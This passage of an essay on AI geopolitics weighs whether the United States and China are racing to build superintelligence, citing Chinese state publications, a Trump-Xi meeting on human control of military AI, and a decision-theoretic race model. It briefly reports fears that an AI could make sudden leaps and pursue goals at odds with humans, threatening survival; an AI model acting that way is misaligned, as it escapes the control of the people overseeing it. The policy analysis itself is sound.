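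In another example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence and either lose control of it or gain a decisive advantage, which it considers equally bad. A government that cares only about national survival would build superintelligence, because 10% is less than 20%. An agreement would only need to bring the chance of a Chinese project below 10% to change that decision.

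### Whether China holds the premise

Katzke and Futerman assume that both governments believe in a decisive advantage. If China's leaders don't, they have less reason to race or to attack an American project, but also less reason to accept intrusive inspections in exchange for American restraint.

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China doesn't appear, at least in public, to be racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's judgement that the story that China is racing for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". But they warn that China may feel forced to race if this story takes hold. They add that the United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful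 H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

Other evidence shows more Chinese interest in AGI. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) reports that Beijing and several provinces began to include AGI in local plans in 2020, and that the State Council's AI+ plan of August 2025 set targets linked to AGI. On its reading, the state pursues frontier breakthroughs and the spread of AI through the economy together because it expects each to help the other. In May 2026, the head of a state research academy wrote in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, that China's leaders regard faster AI development as a strategic question (Yu 2026, *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*). The military's newspaper also published a full-page article on AGI and war in January 2025, according to *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI* (2026).

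None of this shows that Chinese leaders believe the DSA premise, since a government can want AGI for economic growth alone. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Chinese AI companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. Some are close to taking superintelligence seriously too. Zhipu wants its next model to train itself entirely, and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

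Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) quotes a 2025 safety framework in which China's internet regulator warns that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence and compete with humanity for control. In *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview with the state-run China Daily, Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued for putting safety first. But Mint reports that China wants to catch up before it considers slowing down. Some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories think an existential threat is remote, partly because their models are months behind the American ones.

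On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi* warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an intelligence explosion and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese publication. But the article didn't call for slower development, and it may reflect the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. A state that fears losing control of AI, as the article does, sees less value in racing while its rival holds back, which makes a trust dilemma more likely. But this fear doesn't show how much China fears coming second.

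Three days later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's state news agency reported more generally that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control. On 20 November, Trump said that they would put in place "joint guardrails". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement on military decisions.

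The agreement wouldn't restrain a race even if both sides kept it, because it covers how armed forces use AI, not how quickly anyone develops it. It might still make restraint easier later. In a trust dilemma, even non-binding promises can help, since each side wants to hold back if the other does and has a reason to make its intentions clear. Berkowitz (2026) reported in September, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that the two governments have also agreed to hold regular talks.

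Trump's other remarks in Shenzhen were less reassuring. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes him as calling the United States "the world leader in superintelligence" and opposing any global regulation that would control or stifle it. Trump uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, so he was not necessarily claiming that the United States had reached the decisive threshold, but Chinese officials may take the remark more seriously.

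Calls for restraint can arouse suspicion too. When Amodei asked developers to slow down in September, the Chinese tabloid *Global Times* alleged a "hidden agenda" against China's AI industry, according to Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (2026). Amodei had combined his proposal with measures to preserve the American lead, so China would have had to trust a country that openly intended to stay ahead.

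Even if China isn't racing, it may reach superintelligence soon after the United States by copying American work, so its present beliefs don't remove the problem. But they affect how much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down. If the United States slowed down, a fast follower would slow down somewhat too, whereas a determined racer would use the time to overtake. On the public evidence, China looks more like a fast follower, and its leaders have better grounds for believing that the United States is racing than American leaders have for believing that China is.
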